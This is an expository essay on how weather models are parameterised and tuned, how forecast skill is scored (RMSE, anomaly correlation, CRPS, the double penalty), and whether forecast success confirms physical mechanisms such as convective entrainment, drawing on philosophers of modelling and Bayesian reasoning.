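Developers have to settle much of what remains by tuning. They often build a scheme in a model of a single column of air and compare it with a large-eddy simulation, whose grid is fine enough to resolve the main turbulent eddies. Hourdin, Rio and colleagues (2017) write in *Reduction of systematic errors in climate models* that developers have to retune the scheme's free parameters once it runs inside the full three-dimensional model. ECMWF lecture slides (2023) describe the centre's schemes as developed together and "highly tuned for best performance".

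Developers use forecast performance to choose formulas as well as numbers. ECMWF's model used to tie part of the entrainment to the large-scale convergence of moisture. This made the model worse at representing the variability of tropical weather, so the centre replaced it with the dependence on humidity. The failure is evidence against the old formula, but how much the new one helped is less clear, because ECMWF attributes the improvement partly to a variable adjustment time.

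The spreads that Ollinaho and colleagues assigned to their 20 quantities roughly show how loosely theory and measurement constrain them. For the entrainment rate, about two-thirds of the values they drew lie between 26% below and 35% above the standard value. For the mixing length in stable air, the same range runs from about a third to about 1.6 times the standard value. The spreads rest on expert judgement, and they may reflect more than uncertainty about the quantities, because *Constraining stochastic parametrisation schemes using high-resolution simulations* (2019) reports that the developers tuned the size of the perturbations to maximise forecast skill.

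Climate modellers have documented tuning more openly than weather centres, at least in recent years. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 poll of 23 modelling centres, 22 of which said they adjusted parameters. About two-thirds frequently adjusted the formulas for cloud particles, and about half frequently adjusted those for convection. Their main target was the balance between the energy entering and leaving the Earth, whereas weather centres focus more on forecast errors over the next two weeks. Hourdin and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting a parameter also compensates, intentionally or not, for faults elsewhere in the model, and weather models carry the same risk.

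A recent French experiment shows how easily this can happen. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin (2025), in *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2*, ran a global atmospheric model related to the IFS, with a convection scheme of Tiedtke's type, on a 2.6 km grid. The basic entrainment rate was 0.0026 per metre in one run and 0.0036 per metre in another. In the second run they also raised the detrainment rate, slowed the conversion of cloud ice to snow and slightly changed how clouds reflect sunlight.

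| 2007–2009 averages | Entrainment rate (per m) | Ice-to-snow rate (per s) | Infrared leaving Earth (W/m²) | Sunlight absorbed (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 0.0026 | 0.00115 | 239.6 | 240.7 |
| Stronger mixing | 0.0036 | 0.00080 | 239.9 | 240.7 |
| Observed | | | 239.6 | 240.5 |

Both runs match the observed energy flows to within 0.3 W/m², although their entrainment rates differ by almost 40%. The match is therefore not evidence for either rate. Choosing between the rates requires a quantity that the tuning did not target, such as how often heavy rain falls in the tropics, which differs between the two runs.

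### How much physics a good forecast could support

Radiation formulas are based on the best-established physics of any parameterisation. They use the absorption properties of each gas, and Ollinaho and colleagues consider them a good description of radiation in clear skies. The largest errors come from clouds and airborne particles. As with the fundamental laws, a good forecast adds almost no evidence for the physics of absorption, but it could support an assumption about how clouds overlap.

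Formulas for turbulence near the ground are based on a theory that relates the wind and temperature profiles to the flow of heat and momentum. The theory applies to steady conditions over a uniform surface. Much of the land is far from uniform, so success there would show that the theory is useful beyond its intended range. The basic physics of mountain drag is sound, since hills block the wind and set off waves that slow the air higher up. But ECMWF's model has separate formulas for small hills, blocked flow and waves, so a good wind forecast is better evidence for their combined effect than for any one of them.

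Cloud formulas describe real processes such as condensation and freezing, but they depend on thresholds with no exact counterpart in nature. Real cloud forms where the local air is saturated. The model starts to form cloud when the average humidity in a grid box reaches some value below 100%, because parts of the box can be saturated even when the average is not. A successful forecast could support the threshold as a summary of those saturated patches under the conditions tested, but it would not establish a law about droplets.

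The convection scheme is furthest from a literal description, because no thunderstorm corresponds to the single plume in the formula. A good rain forecast does not confirm that clouds entrain air at 0.00175 per metre times a humidity factor. Forecasts could support a broader claim, such as that dry surroundings hinder deep convection. The evidence for that claim would be decent if forecasts were better with the humidity term than without it in both dry and moist regions, and developers had tuned both versions equally carefully.

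### From formula to equation on finer grids

Another way to deal with an uncertain formula is to make it unnecessary by using a finer grid. W then includes more of the rising and sinking air, so the resolved product WΘ accounts for more of the heat transport and the unresolved term shrinks. The model can then calculate the updraught from the equations of motion instead of estimating it with the plume formula.

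Models do not begin to resolve convection at any single grid spacing. Tomassini (2023), in *Confronting the Convective Gray Zone in the Global Configuration of the Met*, reports that the most energetic air motions range in size from under 100 m in shallow convection to tens of kilometres in organised storms. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin cite estimates that a feature must span 4 to 10 grid lengths for a model to represent it properly, which means 36 to 90 km on ECMWF's 9 km grid and about 5 to 13 km on a 1.3 km grid. The first range is wider than most single thunderstorms, while the second overlaps with the widths of large ones. Villalba-Pradas and Tapiador (2021), in *Empirical values and assumptions in the convection schemes of numerical models*, state that realistic convection requires a spacing of about 100 m.

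Meteorologists call the range in between the grey zone, because the grid resolves some of the convection and misses the rest. A full-strength formula would count part of it twice. For grids finer than 8 km, ECMWF therefore lengthens the adjustment time by the factor

1 + [ln(8 km / Δx)]²

where Δx is the grid spacing. The factor is about 1.5 at 4 km and 5.3 at 1 km, so the formula removes instability more slowly and leaves more of the work to the equations of motion. The German weather service derived this factor empirically from model runs over Europe, so even the handover from formula to equation depends on a fitted formula.

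Finer grids are limited mainly by computing power. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving the grid spacing takes about eight times the computing power. Going from 9 km to just over 1 km takes three halvings, or about 500 times the power. Even so, *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) reports a global run of ICON, a German-led model, at 1.25 km, including the ocean, land and carbon cycle. On 20,480 graphics processors, it simulated 145.7 days per day of computing. At that speed a ten-day forecast would take about 1 hour 40 minutes, but it would occupy about 85% of JUPITER, one of the world's largest computers, and ECMWF's ensemble consists of 51 separate forecasts. *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON* (2026) compares this speed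 with that of the best earlier atmospheric models, which would simulate 26 and 17 days per day when rescaled to the same grid.

These figures measure only speed, and a kilometre-scale grid does not automatically simulate weather better. When Geoffroy and Saint-Martin switched off the deep convection formula on a 2.6 km grid, daily amounts of tropical rain became more realistic. But the simulated Earth lost about 5 W/m² too much infrared energy until they retuned the clouds, and they concluded that their model still needed the formula to produce a realistic average climate. Their model uses the hydrostatic approximation, which is poor inside strong updraughts, so the conclusion may not hold for models such as ICON that calculate vertical acceleration. All models at this scale still need parameterisations for radiation, cloud particles, turbulence and much shallow convection.

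A kilometre-scale forecast that succeeds without a deep convection formula would still be better evidence about thunderstorms, because the updraughts would follow from the equations of motion, with no entrainment rate for a developer to adjust. Doubt would remain about the clouds and small eddies. In the French model, for example, developers raised the assumed fall speed of snow and ice from 0.9 m/s on the coarse grids to 4 m/s at 1.3 km, based on trial results.

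Fine simulations can also improve coarser models through machine learning. Developers run a simulation that resolves more of the convection, average its output over large boxes, and train a neural network to predict the average effect from the average conditions. The network then replaces a parameterisation inside a physics-based model. At each step it receives the state of the column and returns the changes in temperature and humidity. Shipway and colleagues suggest that the network could represent more complicated behaviour than a conventional formula with the same amount of computation, or do the same job with less. Modellers can also train a network together with the equations of motion, as in the hybrid model NeuralGCM.

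Replacing the plume with a network changes what a forecast can test, because the network has no entrainment rate and its numbers have no individual physical meaning. If a network trained only on a fine simulation improves real forecasts, that is some evidence that the simulation represents the average effect of convection correctly. The evidence is weaker if developers then adjust the network against observed weather, for the same reason as with a tuned plume.

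## How forecast skill is measured

Meteorologists usually score a forecast on its anomalies, the departures from the average climate for the place and time of year. Otherwise a forecast would get credit just for predicting that Iceland will be colder than Spain. The usual variable is 500 hPa height, the altitude at which the pressure is 500 hPa. It averages about 5.5 km, and its highs and lows show the large-scale flow.

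### Three scores for one forecast

Suppose a forecast gives these height anomalies at three places:

| Place | Forecast (m) | Observed (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +80 | +60 | +20 |
| B | −40 | −50 | +10 |
| C | +20 | −10 | +30 |

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error:

RMSE = √[(20² + 10² + 30²) / 3] = √466.7 ≈ 21.6 m

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so place C accounts for 900 of the 1,400 total. The forecast is also too high everywhere, by 20 m on average. Meteorologists call this average error the bias. Removing it would cut the RMSE to about 8 m.

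The anomaly correlation measures how well the pattern of forecast anomalies f matches the pattern of observed anomalies o:

AC = Σfo / √(Σf² × Σo²) = 6,600 / √(8,400 × 6,200) ≈ 0.91

A perfect match would give an uncentred correlation of 1. The centred version first subtracts each map's own average, which removes the bias and raises the correlation to 0.99 here. Neither version changes when all the forecast anomalies are too strong or too weak by the same factor. If the forecast had doubled every anomaly, the uncentred correlation would still be 0.91, but the RMSE would be 67 m.

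A skill score compares the mean squared error (MSE) with that of a baseline. A forecaster who predicted average climate would give an anomaly of zero everywhere, with an MSE of 6,200/3, or about 2,067 m². The skill score is then

SS = 1 − MSE_forecast / MSE_baseline = 1 − 466.7 / 2,066.7 ≈ 0.77

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio of RMSEs instead of MSEs, with persistence as the baseline. With RMSEs and the climate baseline, the forecast above would score only 0.52. The choice of baseline also matters, because persistence is hard to beat a few hours ahead and easy to beat after a week, while the reverse is true of climate. Two published skill scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula and baseline.

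ECMWF computes its standard upper-air scores on a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart, or about 170 km from north to south. The spacing follows an international agreement and lets centres with different grids compare results. At this spacing, the scores contain almost no direct information about single thunderstorms.

### Scoring probabilities

An ensemble gives a range of possible values instead of one, so it needs a different score. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

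CRPS = ∫ [P_f(x) − P_o(x)]² dx

Here P_f(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or less, and P_o(x) is 0 for x below the observed value and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose three ensemble members predict 2, 4 and 6 °C, and the observed temperature is 5 °C. Between 2 and 4 °C, the forecast probability is 1/3 and should be 0, which adds 2 × 1/9. Between 4 and 5 °C, it is 2/3 and should be 0, which adds 4/9. Between 5 and 6 °C, it is 2/3 and should be 1, which adds 1/9. The total is 0.78 °C. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS equals the size of the error, so predicting only the ensemble's average of 4 °C would have scored 1 °C.

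The CRPS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. For example, a score could penalize forecasters by the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the score rewards exaggeration. If the penalty is the squared gap, the expected penalties are 0.21 for 70% and 0.30 for 100%, and stating 70% gives the lowest expected penalty of any forecast. The CRPS adds up this squared gap over every possible threshold.

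### Why blurred forecasts score well

Suppose a storm lowers the pressure by 30 hPa at one grid point, and a forecast puts an identical storm at the next point. The forecast is wrong by 30 hPa at both points, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting a false one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The squared errors add up to 1,800 hPa², while a forecast with no storm at all would be wrong at only one point and total 900 hPa².

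If the available evidence makes the two positions equally likely, a forecast of a sharp storm at either one has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1,800 the other half, for an average of 900. A forecast of a 15 hPa dip at both points always scores 450, half that average, even though it looks like neither possible outcome. In general, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the possible outcomes. When a sharp storm could be in many different positions, that average is a broad, shallow low.

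For a whole map, the trade-off depends on the typical size of the forecast anomalies, s_f, the typical size of the observed ones, s_o, and the uncentred anomaly correlation r:

MSE = s_f² + s_o² − 2 r s_f s_o

The error is smallest when s_f = r s_o, so the less accurate the forecast pattern, the more its anomalies must be shrunk to minimize the error. In the three-place example, shrinking them by about a fifth lowers the RMSE from 21.6 to 18.4 m, although it adds no information about the weather. The table shows how much shrinking can reduce the RMSE, expressed as a multiple of s_o.

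| Anomaly correlation | RMSE with anomalies of realistic size | RMSE with anomalies shrunk to the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Shrinking a forecast toward average climate barely reduces the RMSE of a good short forecast, but reduces it a lot at longer lead times. Once the correlation falls below 0.5, a forecast with realistic weather systems has a larger RMSE than one that predicts average climate.

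A model can lower its root-mean-square error (RMSE) by suppressing features it cannot predict. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) collected ten-day forecasts for 2024 from models at 11 institutions. After day 7, a learned model from the China Meteorological Administration achieved the lowest RMSE for temperature at 500 hPa by suppressing such features. By day 10 its winds had lost energy even in patterns about 8,000 km across, and its forecasts resembled an ensemble average. The project also included hybrids, in which a learned model steers the large-scale flow of a physics-based one. The hybrids' errors were 0.1 to 0.2 K larger than those of the learned models that steered them, apparently because the hybrids restored smaller weather systems.

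A blurred forecast is the right one for a user who wants the smallest squared error. But that score can mislead anyone who uses it to judge physics, because a change that makes the simulated weather more realistic can make the score worse. In 2021 ECMWF revised its treatment of clouds and moisture, and high cloud in its forecasts became more all-or-nothing. Haiden and colleagues report that the scatter of the errors in total cloud cover increased and has not come back down. Yet forecasts of solar radiation improved, because changes in cloud thickness compensated for changes in cloud extent. Developers who looked only at cloud cover would have concluded that the new physics was worse.

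Ensembles avoid part of the problem because each member can contain a sharp storm, while the differences between members show the uncertainty in its location. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, notes that making an ensemble's probabilities more reliable improves any proper score. By contrast, when a single forecast is scored by squared error, correcting its bias improves the score, but restoring realistic variability can worsen it.

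### Observations or an analysis as the truth

All these scores require a stand-in for the actual weather. Instrument readings are the obvious choice, despite their gaps and errors. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) warns that these errors, both random and systematic, can be much larger than those of an analysis.

Observations also need some processing before forecasts can be compared with them. When ECMWF verifies temperature at weather stations, it corrects for the difference between the real height of the ground and its height in the model. It also discards wind readings that differ from the forecast by 15 m/s or more, which could remove a forecast's largest error from the record.

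An analysis covers the whole globe, and its values, like the forecast's, are averages over grid boxes. Its drawback is that it contains the model's own short forecast. Suppose a model runs 1 degree too warm over part of the ocean, and the few observations there have a weight K of 0.2, as in the earlier example of data assimilation. The analysis removes a fifth of the error and stays 0.8 degrees too warm. When meteorologists score a forecast that is 1 degree too warm against that analysis, it appears only 0.2 degrees too warm. If K were 0.9, it would appear 0.9 degrees too warm.

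Rain is an extreme case, because good global observations of it are scarce. *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024) uses short ECMWF forecasts in place of observations to demonstrate a scoring method. The paper acknowledges that light rain will be too widespread in both the forecast being tested and the short forecast it is scored against, so the scores will not reveal this error. The scores serve to test the method, but they would be badly misleading as evidence about the model's rain physics.

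The choice of reference can change which model looks best. National centres exchange scores through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), and each checks its forecasts against its own analysis. When scored this way, ECMWF does not lead in two-day forecasts of tropical wind at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, but it has the smallest overall error for tropical winds when forecasts are checked against observations. Haiden and colleagues point out that smoother analyses and forecasts can reduce the RMSE, an advantage that shrinks when forecasts are compared with balloon measurements.

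*HealDA* (2026) measured how large this effect can be. HealDA is a learned system that estimates the state of the atmosphere, and its analyses are smoother than ERA5. Forecasts from every model tested, even ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, scored better against HealDA's analyses than against ERA5. The difference was equivalent to 12 to 24 hours of lead time. For comparison, ECMWF's advantage over other physics-based centres in upper-air forecasts is about 8 hours.

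Comparisons between models are fairer when every model is scored against a common reference. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues use analyses from several centres, so that no model is compared only with its own centre's analysis. Learned models raise a similar problem because most of them were trained on ERA5. Wahl (2026) of the German weather service explains that a score against ERA5 therefore measures how well such a model reproduces that reanalysis.

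According to *Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors* (2021), the RMSE of 500 hPa height is less sensitive than many scores to systematic errors in the analysis. This is one reason to trust the long record of that score.

### The record since 1981

Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been in 2005. They measured accuracy by the anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height, counting a forecast as useful above 60% and highly accurate above 80%. Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* quotes the UK Met Office describing a similar pace, with a four-day forecast now as good as a one-day forecast was 30 years ago.

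ECMWF's headline curve shows, for each month since 1981, the lead time at which the correlation drops below 80%. It rises over the decades but varies from year to year, partly because some years' weather is easier to predict. In the 2025 evaluation, Haiden and colleagues saw no clear recent improvement in the curve, but the RMSE of the six-day forecast, averaged over 12 months, reached its lowest value so far in both hemispheres. The northern result is better evidence of real progress, because the forecast improved there even though persistence had become less accurate. In the south, persistence had also become more accurate, so more predictable weather may have contributed to the improvement.

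Forecast scores depend partly on how predictable the weather was, so ECMWF also uses a frozen forecasting system as a baseline. The system behind ERA5 produces forecasts for the same dates, and comparing the current model's skill with theirs gives a clearer measure of what the upgrades have achieved. A frozen system's skill can still change, however. ECMWF found that the anomaly correlation of ERA-Interim, an older system, had been rising by about 1.5% per decade since 2001, most likely because the observations had improved.

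The newest figures are in *Forecast performance 2025*. An upgrade in November 2024 improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent. Haiden and Chevallier, who wrote the report, call it the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. ECMWF's advisory committee of national weather services called it the largest since another upgrade "several years ago". Learned models have since overtaken the physics-based model on most of these scores.

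Progress near the ground is harder to express in days. Haiden (2026) estimates that ECMWF's forecasts of temperature at 2 m are improving by about 1% per year. The share of the centre's ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors, defined as a CRPS above 5 K, has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. Rain remains much harder to forecast. About a week ahead, ECMWF's probability forecasts of daily rain outside the tropics have a CRPS only about 10% better than a forecast based on average climate. The well-known curve of rising skill therefore mainly measures how well models predict the large-scale flow and is not a good guide to how well they represent rain clouds.

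### Three kinds of realism

Ben-Bouallègue, who works at ECMWF, distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a forecast realistic.

| Kind of realism | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Is this forecast close to what happened? | Verification, with scores such as RMSE or CRPS |
| Structural | Do the forecasts have the same statistics as the observations? | Diagnostics, such as bias, variability and ensemble spread |
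| Physical | Could this forecast happen, given what is known about nature? | Falsification, a search for violations of physical knowledge |

A forecast of a single event can be good by one measure and poor by another. Ben-Bouallègue cites an earlier study of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. In that study, the machine-learning models predicted the storm's track well, but they generally underestimated its strongest winds and sometimes represented its intensification poorly.

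If forecasts were perfect, the three kinds would form a hierarchy. A forecast that always matched the weather exactly would also have the right statistics and obey physics, because the weather does. A forecast with perfect statistics would always be physically possible, but it could still be wrong on any given day. Weather drawn at random from past Januaries, for example, has the statistics of January but doesn't help predict the weather on the 15th. A forecast that obeys physics can still have the wrong statistics and fail to match the weather, as happens with physics-based models that have persistent biases.

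The third test is still necessary when a model scores well on the first two, because the hierarchy holds only for perfect scores. A forecast can score nearly perfectly and still be physically impossible. If a learned model predicts −0.1 mm of rain on a dry day, its squared error is a hundred times smaller than that of a model that predicts 1 mm, even though rainfall cannot be negative. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues cite forecasts of negative rain as a clear case of falsification.

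The usual scores treat each place and each variable separately, so they can miss large physical errors. If you take an ensemble of 51 forecasts and shuffle the values among its members independently at each grid point, the average and spread at each point stay the same, and so does the CRPS. But on each member's map, pressure now jumps up and down between neighbouring points.

A power spectrum, which shows how much variation a map has at each length scale, can be used to detect that trick, but not a subtler one in which every map is left intact and each ensemble member is given the winds of a different member. The scores and spectra for height and for wind stay the same, although in many places the wind now blows straight across the lines of equal pressure, which violates geostrophic balance. Perfect statistical consistency would have to include the relations between all variables at all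 places, but in practice meteorologists check a modest number of summaries.

Physical realism is hard to check directly. Ben-Bouallègue says there is still debate about how to measure it and whether it can be reduced to a number. Some checks are simple, such as looking for negative rain, but others are demanding even for physics-based models. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues note that some of these models have trouble balancing their energy budgets. An experienced forecaster who studies individual maps may catch mistakes that look statistically ordinary, but this is slow and partly subjective.

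Physical realism in this sense is also a property of the forecast, so it does not show how a program produced that forecast. A forecaster who copied a map from the old British index would have produced a physically possible forecast without using any physics.

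## The argument from forecast skill to physical mechanism

A forecast score shows how close a forecast came to the weather, but not why. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about thunderstorms from a score needs further premises. With M standing for the mechanism in question, the argument runs:

1. The model represents M, and the forecast depends on that representation.
2. The forecast beats an otherwise equal forecast in which M is absent or altered.
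3. Nothing else explains the gain.
4. Such a gain would be unlikely if the model badly misrepresented M.

The conclusion is that the model's account of M is probably about right, for the scales and conditions tested.

For example, let M be the claim that dry surroundings weaken a thunderstorm by diluting the rising air. ECMWF's convection formula represents M with a term that makes rising air take in more outside air where humidity is low. Premise 1 would fail for a one-day forecast of 500 hPa height, which hardly depends on convection, but should hold for a one-week forecast of tropical rain. To meet premise 2, a meteorologist runs the model with and without the humidity term from the same starting states.

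A good forecast cannot replace this comparison, because the program calculates the effects of many processes at once. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz warned in 1967 that the importance of any one feature, such as mountains or moisture, is no easier to see in a computed atmosphere than in the real one. Parker cites this warning to explain why scientists learn more by switching a process off or simplifying it. Charney had pointed out in 1955 that although nobody could run a controlled experiment on the atmosphere, the computer let meteorologists work out what a physical hypothesis implied and check the result.

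Premise 3 excludes explanations such as luck, tuning or a second change to the program. Even if the first three premises are true, they show only that the humidity term improves this model. Premise 4 connects the improvement to real clouds, and it is the hardest of the four to defend.

### A match is not a proof

The best-known criticism of this kind of reasoning comes from outside meteorology. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, that is, prove it true. They took most of their examples from hydrology and geochemistry, where governments were using models to judge the safety of nuclear waste sites.

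It is a fallacy to reason that a correct humidity term would improve the forecast, that the forecast improved, and that the humidity term is therefore correct. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. Suppose a colleague says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise a paper. Finding her at home revising it the next day doesn't show that it is raining, because she may have decided to work on the paper despite good weather.

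Oreskes and her colleagues added that models are non-unique, meaning that more than one construction can produce the same output. For example, two errors may cancel without anyone being able to tell. They also cited a review of five groundwater models. Developers had adjusted all five to fit past data, but none predicted the future accurately.

The four-premise argument survives the logical objection because its conclusion is qualified by "probably". Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions can support a hypothesis without proving it, and that more numerous and more diverse successes support it better. The non-uniqueness objection is harder to answer. If a rival account of convection would have produced the same gain, premise 4 is false, however carefully the meteorologist ran the comparison.

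The atmospheric scientists Steyn and Galmarini answered the 1994 paper directly in *Evaluating the Predictive and Explanatory Value of Atmospheric Numerical Models* (2008). They agreed that no one can prove an atmospheric model true, but thought it unreasonable to call the value of weather forecasts "open to question". Governments pay for the forecasts, millions of people plan by them, and meteorologists keep scoring them against the actual weather. Steyn and Galmarini also found that some modellers had drawn the wrong lesson from the paper. In nine atmospheric studies that cited it, the impossibility of proof had discouraged modellers from fully evaluating their models.

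This is a good defence of forecasts as predictions, but it does not show that the models represent the physical mechanism correctly. Steyn and Galmarini claim that models can explain as well as predict. A scientist can extract each term of the conservation equations from a simulation, compare their sizes, and judge which processes drove a storm. This works only if each process has roughly its true strength in the model, which is what the argument from skill is supposed to establish. They recognise part of the problem, since they want modellers to check the simulated storm against field data before using it to explain anything.

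### Credit and blame in a bundle of assumptions

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction from it, the physicist has to add other assumptions, such as ones about the instruments and the conditions. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Oreskes and colleagues call these added assumptions auxiliary hypotheses, and a weather forecast depends on many of them. For example, a test of the humidity term also relies on the analysis, the radiation and cloud formulas, the grid, the program code and the method that converts radar echoes into amounts of rain.

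A failed forecast may be only weak evidence against M. Suppose a meteorologist is 90% sure of M and 60% sure that everything else in the bundle is right. If the two are independent, errors never cancel, and the forecast fails whenever either is wrong, then it fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. After a failure, the meteorologist should still be 78% sure of M, but only 13% sure of the rest. It is therefore often reasonable to blame another part of the model, though a scientist who always does so will never learn that M is wrong.

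Premise 2 partly solves Duhem's problem. The forecasts with and without the humidity term share the same analysis, grid and radiation formula, so a mistake in any of these affects both. If one forecast is clearly better, the humidity term must have made the difference.

A formula may produce the better forecast for a bad reason, however. If the radiation formula makes the tropics 1 degree too warm, a false convection formula that cools them by 0.8 degrees will improve the forecast. The assumptions that both versions of the model share cancel out only if they do not interact with the part that changed, and in a weather model most parts interact. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg call this difficulty holism.

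Premise 3 therefore depends on how well scientists know the possible alternatives. Parker describes a parallel case in climate science. Climate models reproduce the warming of the late twentieth century when they include both human and natural influences, but not when they include only natural ones. The conclusion that human influences were necessary follows only if scientists have identified all the important natural influences and represented them adequately. Some critics reject the conclusion on these grounds, proposing cosmic rays as a missing influence. In weather forecasting, the missing alternative is more often an error elsewhere in the program that the developers may not know about.

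### True or merely adequate

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, questions whether it makes sense to confirm a model at all. Scientists usually know that some of a model's assumptions are false. For example, a model may use a single plume to represent every convective cloud in a grid box. Observations can hardly raise the probability of something already known to be false, but they can support the claim that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

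Her example is a program that simulates storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the water at certain places will exceed a dangerous level within 48 hours. The program is adequate for that purpose if forecasters who use it in their usual way are very likely to get the right answer. It could meet this standard because all its important errors are small, or because some are large but mostly cancel, and a record of correct warnings is not enough to tell which.

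A user who thinks that good forecasts have confirmed the whole model may trust it for a task it has never performed, such as simulating a warmer climate. That trust is misplaced if the model's errors cancel only under present conditions.

Parker's view allows scientists to learn about mechanisms. She accepts that they can test a modelling assumption whose approximate truth is still in question, such as an equation relating two quantities. A model's purpose can also include predicting correctly "for roughly the right reasons". To test for that, an evaluator compares both the final result and the variables that contribute to it with observations. For the humidity term, the evaluator would check cloud-top heights and the moisture left in the surrounding air as well as the rain. If the errors in all of them are small, it is less likely that the rain forecast was right only because errors cancelled.

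In a symposium published as *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker, 2009), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd held that agreement with observations confirms climate models, while Parker replied that it confirms only their adequacy for particular purposes. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, explains that she uses "confirming a model" as shorthand for confirming that it resembles the world in stated respects and degrees. She allows that one part of a model may describe a real process while another corresponds to nothing. The argument from skill requires only this limited kind of confirmation, since its conclusion concerns one mechanism and not the whole program.

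### Experiments on a program

Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that models are useful mainly as guides to further study. In 2001 the philosophers Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe made a much stronger claim, that a simulation can literally be an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), they reasoned that if certain formal relations hold between the physical system, a model of it and the computer running the program, the simulation works like an instrument for detecting real phenomena. A scientist who runs it under controlled conditions would then obtain empirical data about the world.

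According to the encyclopedia, hardly any simulation meets these conditions, because simulations idealise and approximate far more than Norton and Suppe allowed. Other critics draw too sharp a contrast when they object that a chemist experiments on the actual chemicals, while a simulator experiments only on a model. Medical researchers often test a drug on mice to learn how it affects people, and they need a further argument that the result carries over.

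Meteorologists do not need Norton and Suppe's full claim. When they remove the humidity term and rerun the forecasts, they are experimenting on a program. Premise 2 is easier to meet here than in most laboratories because they control the change completely and can repeat it as often as they like. They can learn about the atmosphere from this experiment only by comparing both sets of forecasts with observations.

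### How far a gain should change belief

Probability theory can make premise 4 more precise. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of M after a meteorologist has observed a gain in forecast accuracy:

P(M | gain) = P(gain | M) P(M) / [P(gain | M) P(M) + P(gain | not M) P(not M)]

P(M) is the probability of M before seeing the gain, and P(gain | M) is the probability of the gain if M is right. "Not M" means here that the model badly misrepresents the mechanism. Suppose P(M) is 0.5, and the gain has a probability of 0.8 if M is right and 0.4 if M is wrong. The probability of M given the gain is then (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 67%.

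Suppose the developers tuned the model after adding M. A wrong formula with a few adjustable numbers might well have improved the score too, so the probability of a gain if M is wrong rises to 0.7. The same gain now raises belief in M from 50% to only 53%.

The result is very different if M predicts a pattern that few other explanations would produce. If the pattern has a probability of 0.8 when M is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, observing it raises belief in M to 89%. The table also shows the results for a mechanism that seemed unlikely beforehand.

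| Observed result | Probability if M is right | Probability if M is wrong | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better average score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 18% |
| Better average score after tuning | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% | 11% |
| Distinctive pattern | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 47% |

The last column shows that the four premises are not enough. Even a gain that would be very surprising if M were wrong may not make M probable if M was implausible to begin with. The argument also needs the assumption that there was already decent reason to take M seriously.

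Evidence from outside forecasting can supply that reason. Lloyd cites a US Department of Energy programme that measures water vapour, clouds and radiation at heavily instrumented sites. Its data, together with satellite data, showed that the water vapour values used in climate models were in the right range. Observations and high-resolution simulations had already suggested that dry air inhibits deep convection, so a meteorologist could reasonably start with a probability above 50% for the humidity term. Lloyd considers this kind of support particularly strong because it does not depend on the model's predictions.

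The probabilities in the table are invented, and nobody can measure them exactly. The probability of a gain if M is wrong is especially hard to estimate, because M can be wrong in many ways. Suppose the 50% chance that M is wrong includes a chance of about 17% that one particular rival is right. The rival would produce the gain with probability 0.9, and the other alternatives would produce it with probability 0.15. The average is still 0.4, so belief in M still rises to 67%. But belief in the rival also rises, from 17% to 25%, while belief in the other alternatives falls from 33% to 8%. The forecasts make the poor explanations much less likely but do little to help choose between M and the rival, which is an example of non-uniqueness. A rival that nobody has thought of does not appear in the calculation.

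### Varied evidence

Several gains can support M more strongly than one. If the gains are independent, and each has a probability of 0.8 when M is right and 0.4 when M is wrong, two of them raise belief in M from 50% to 80%. Three raise it to 89%, as much as the distinctive pattern did. Lloyd relies on a more general result by the philosopher Branden Fitelson, who showed that two independent pieces of supporting evidence confirm a hypothesis more strongly than either one alone.

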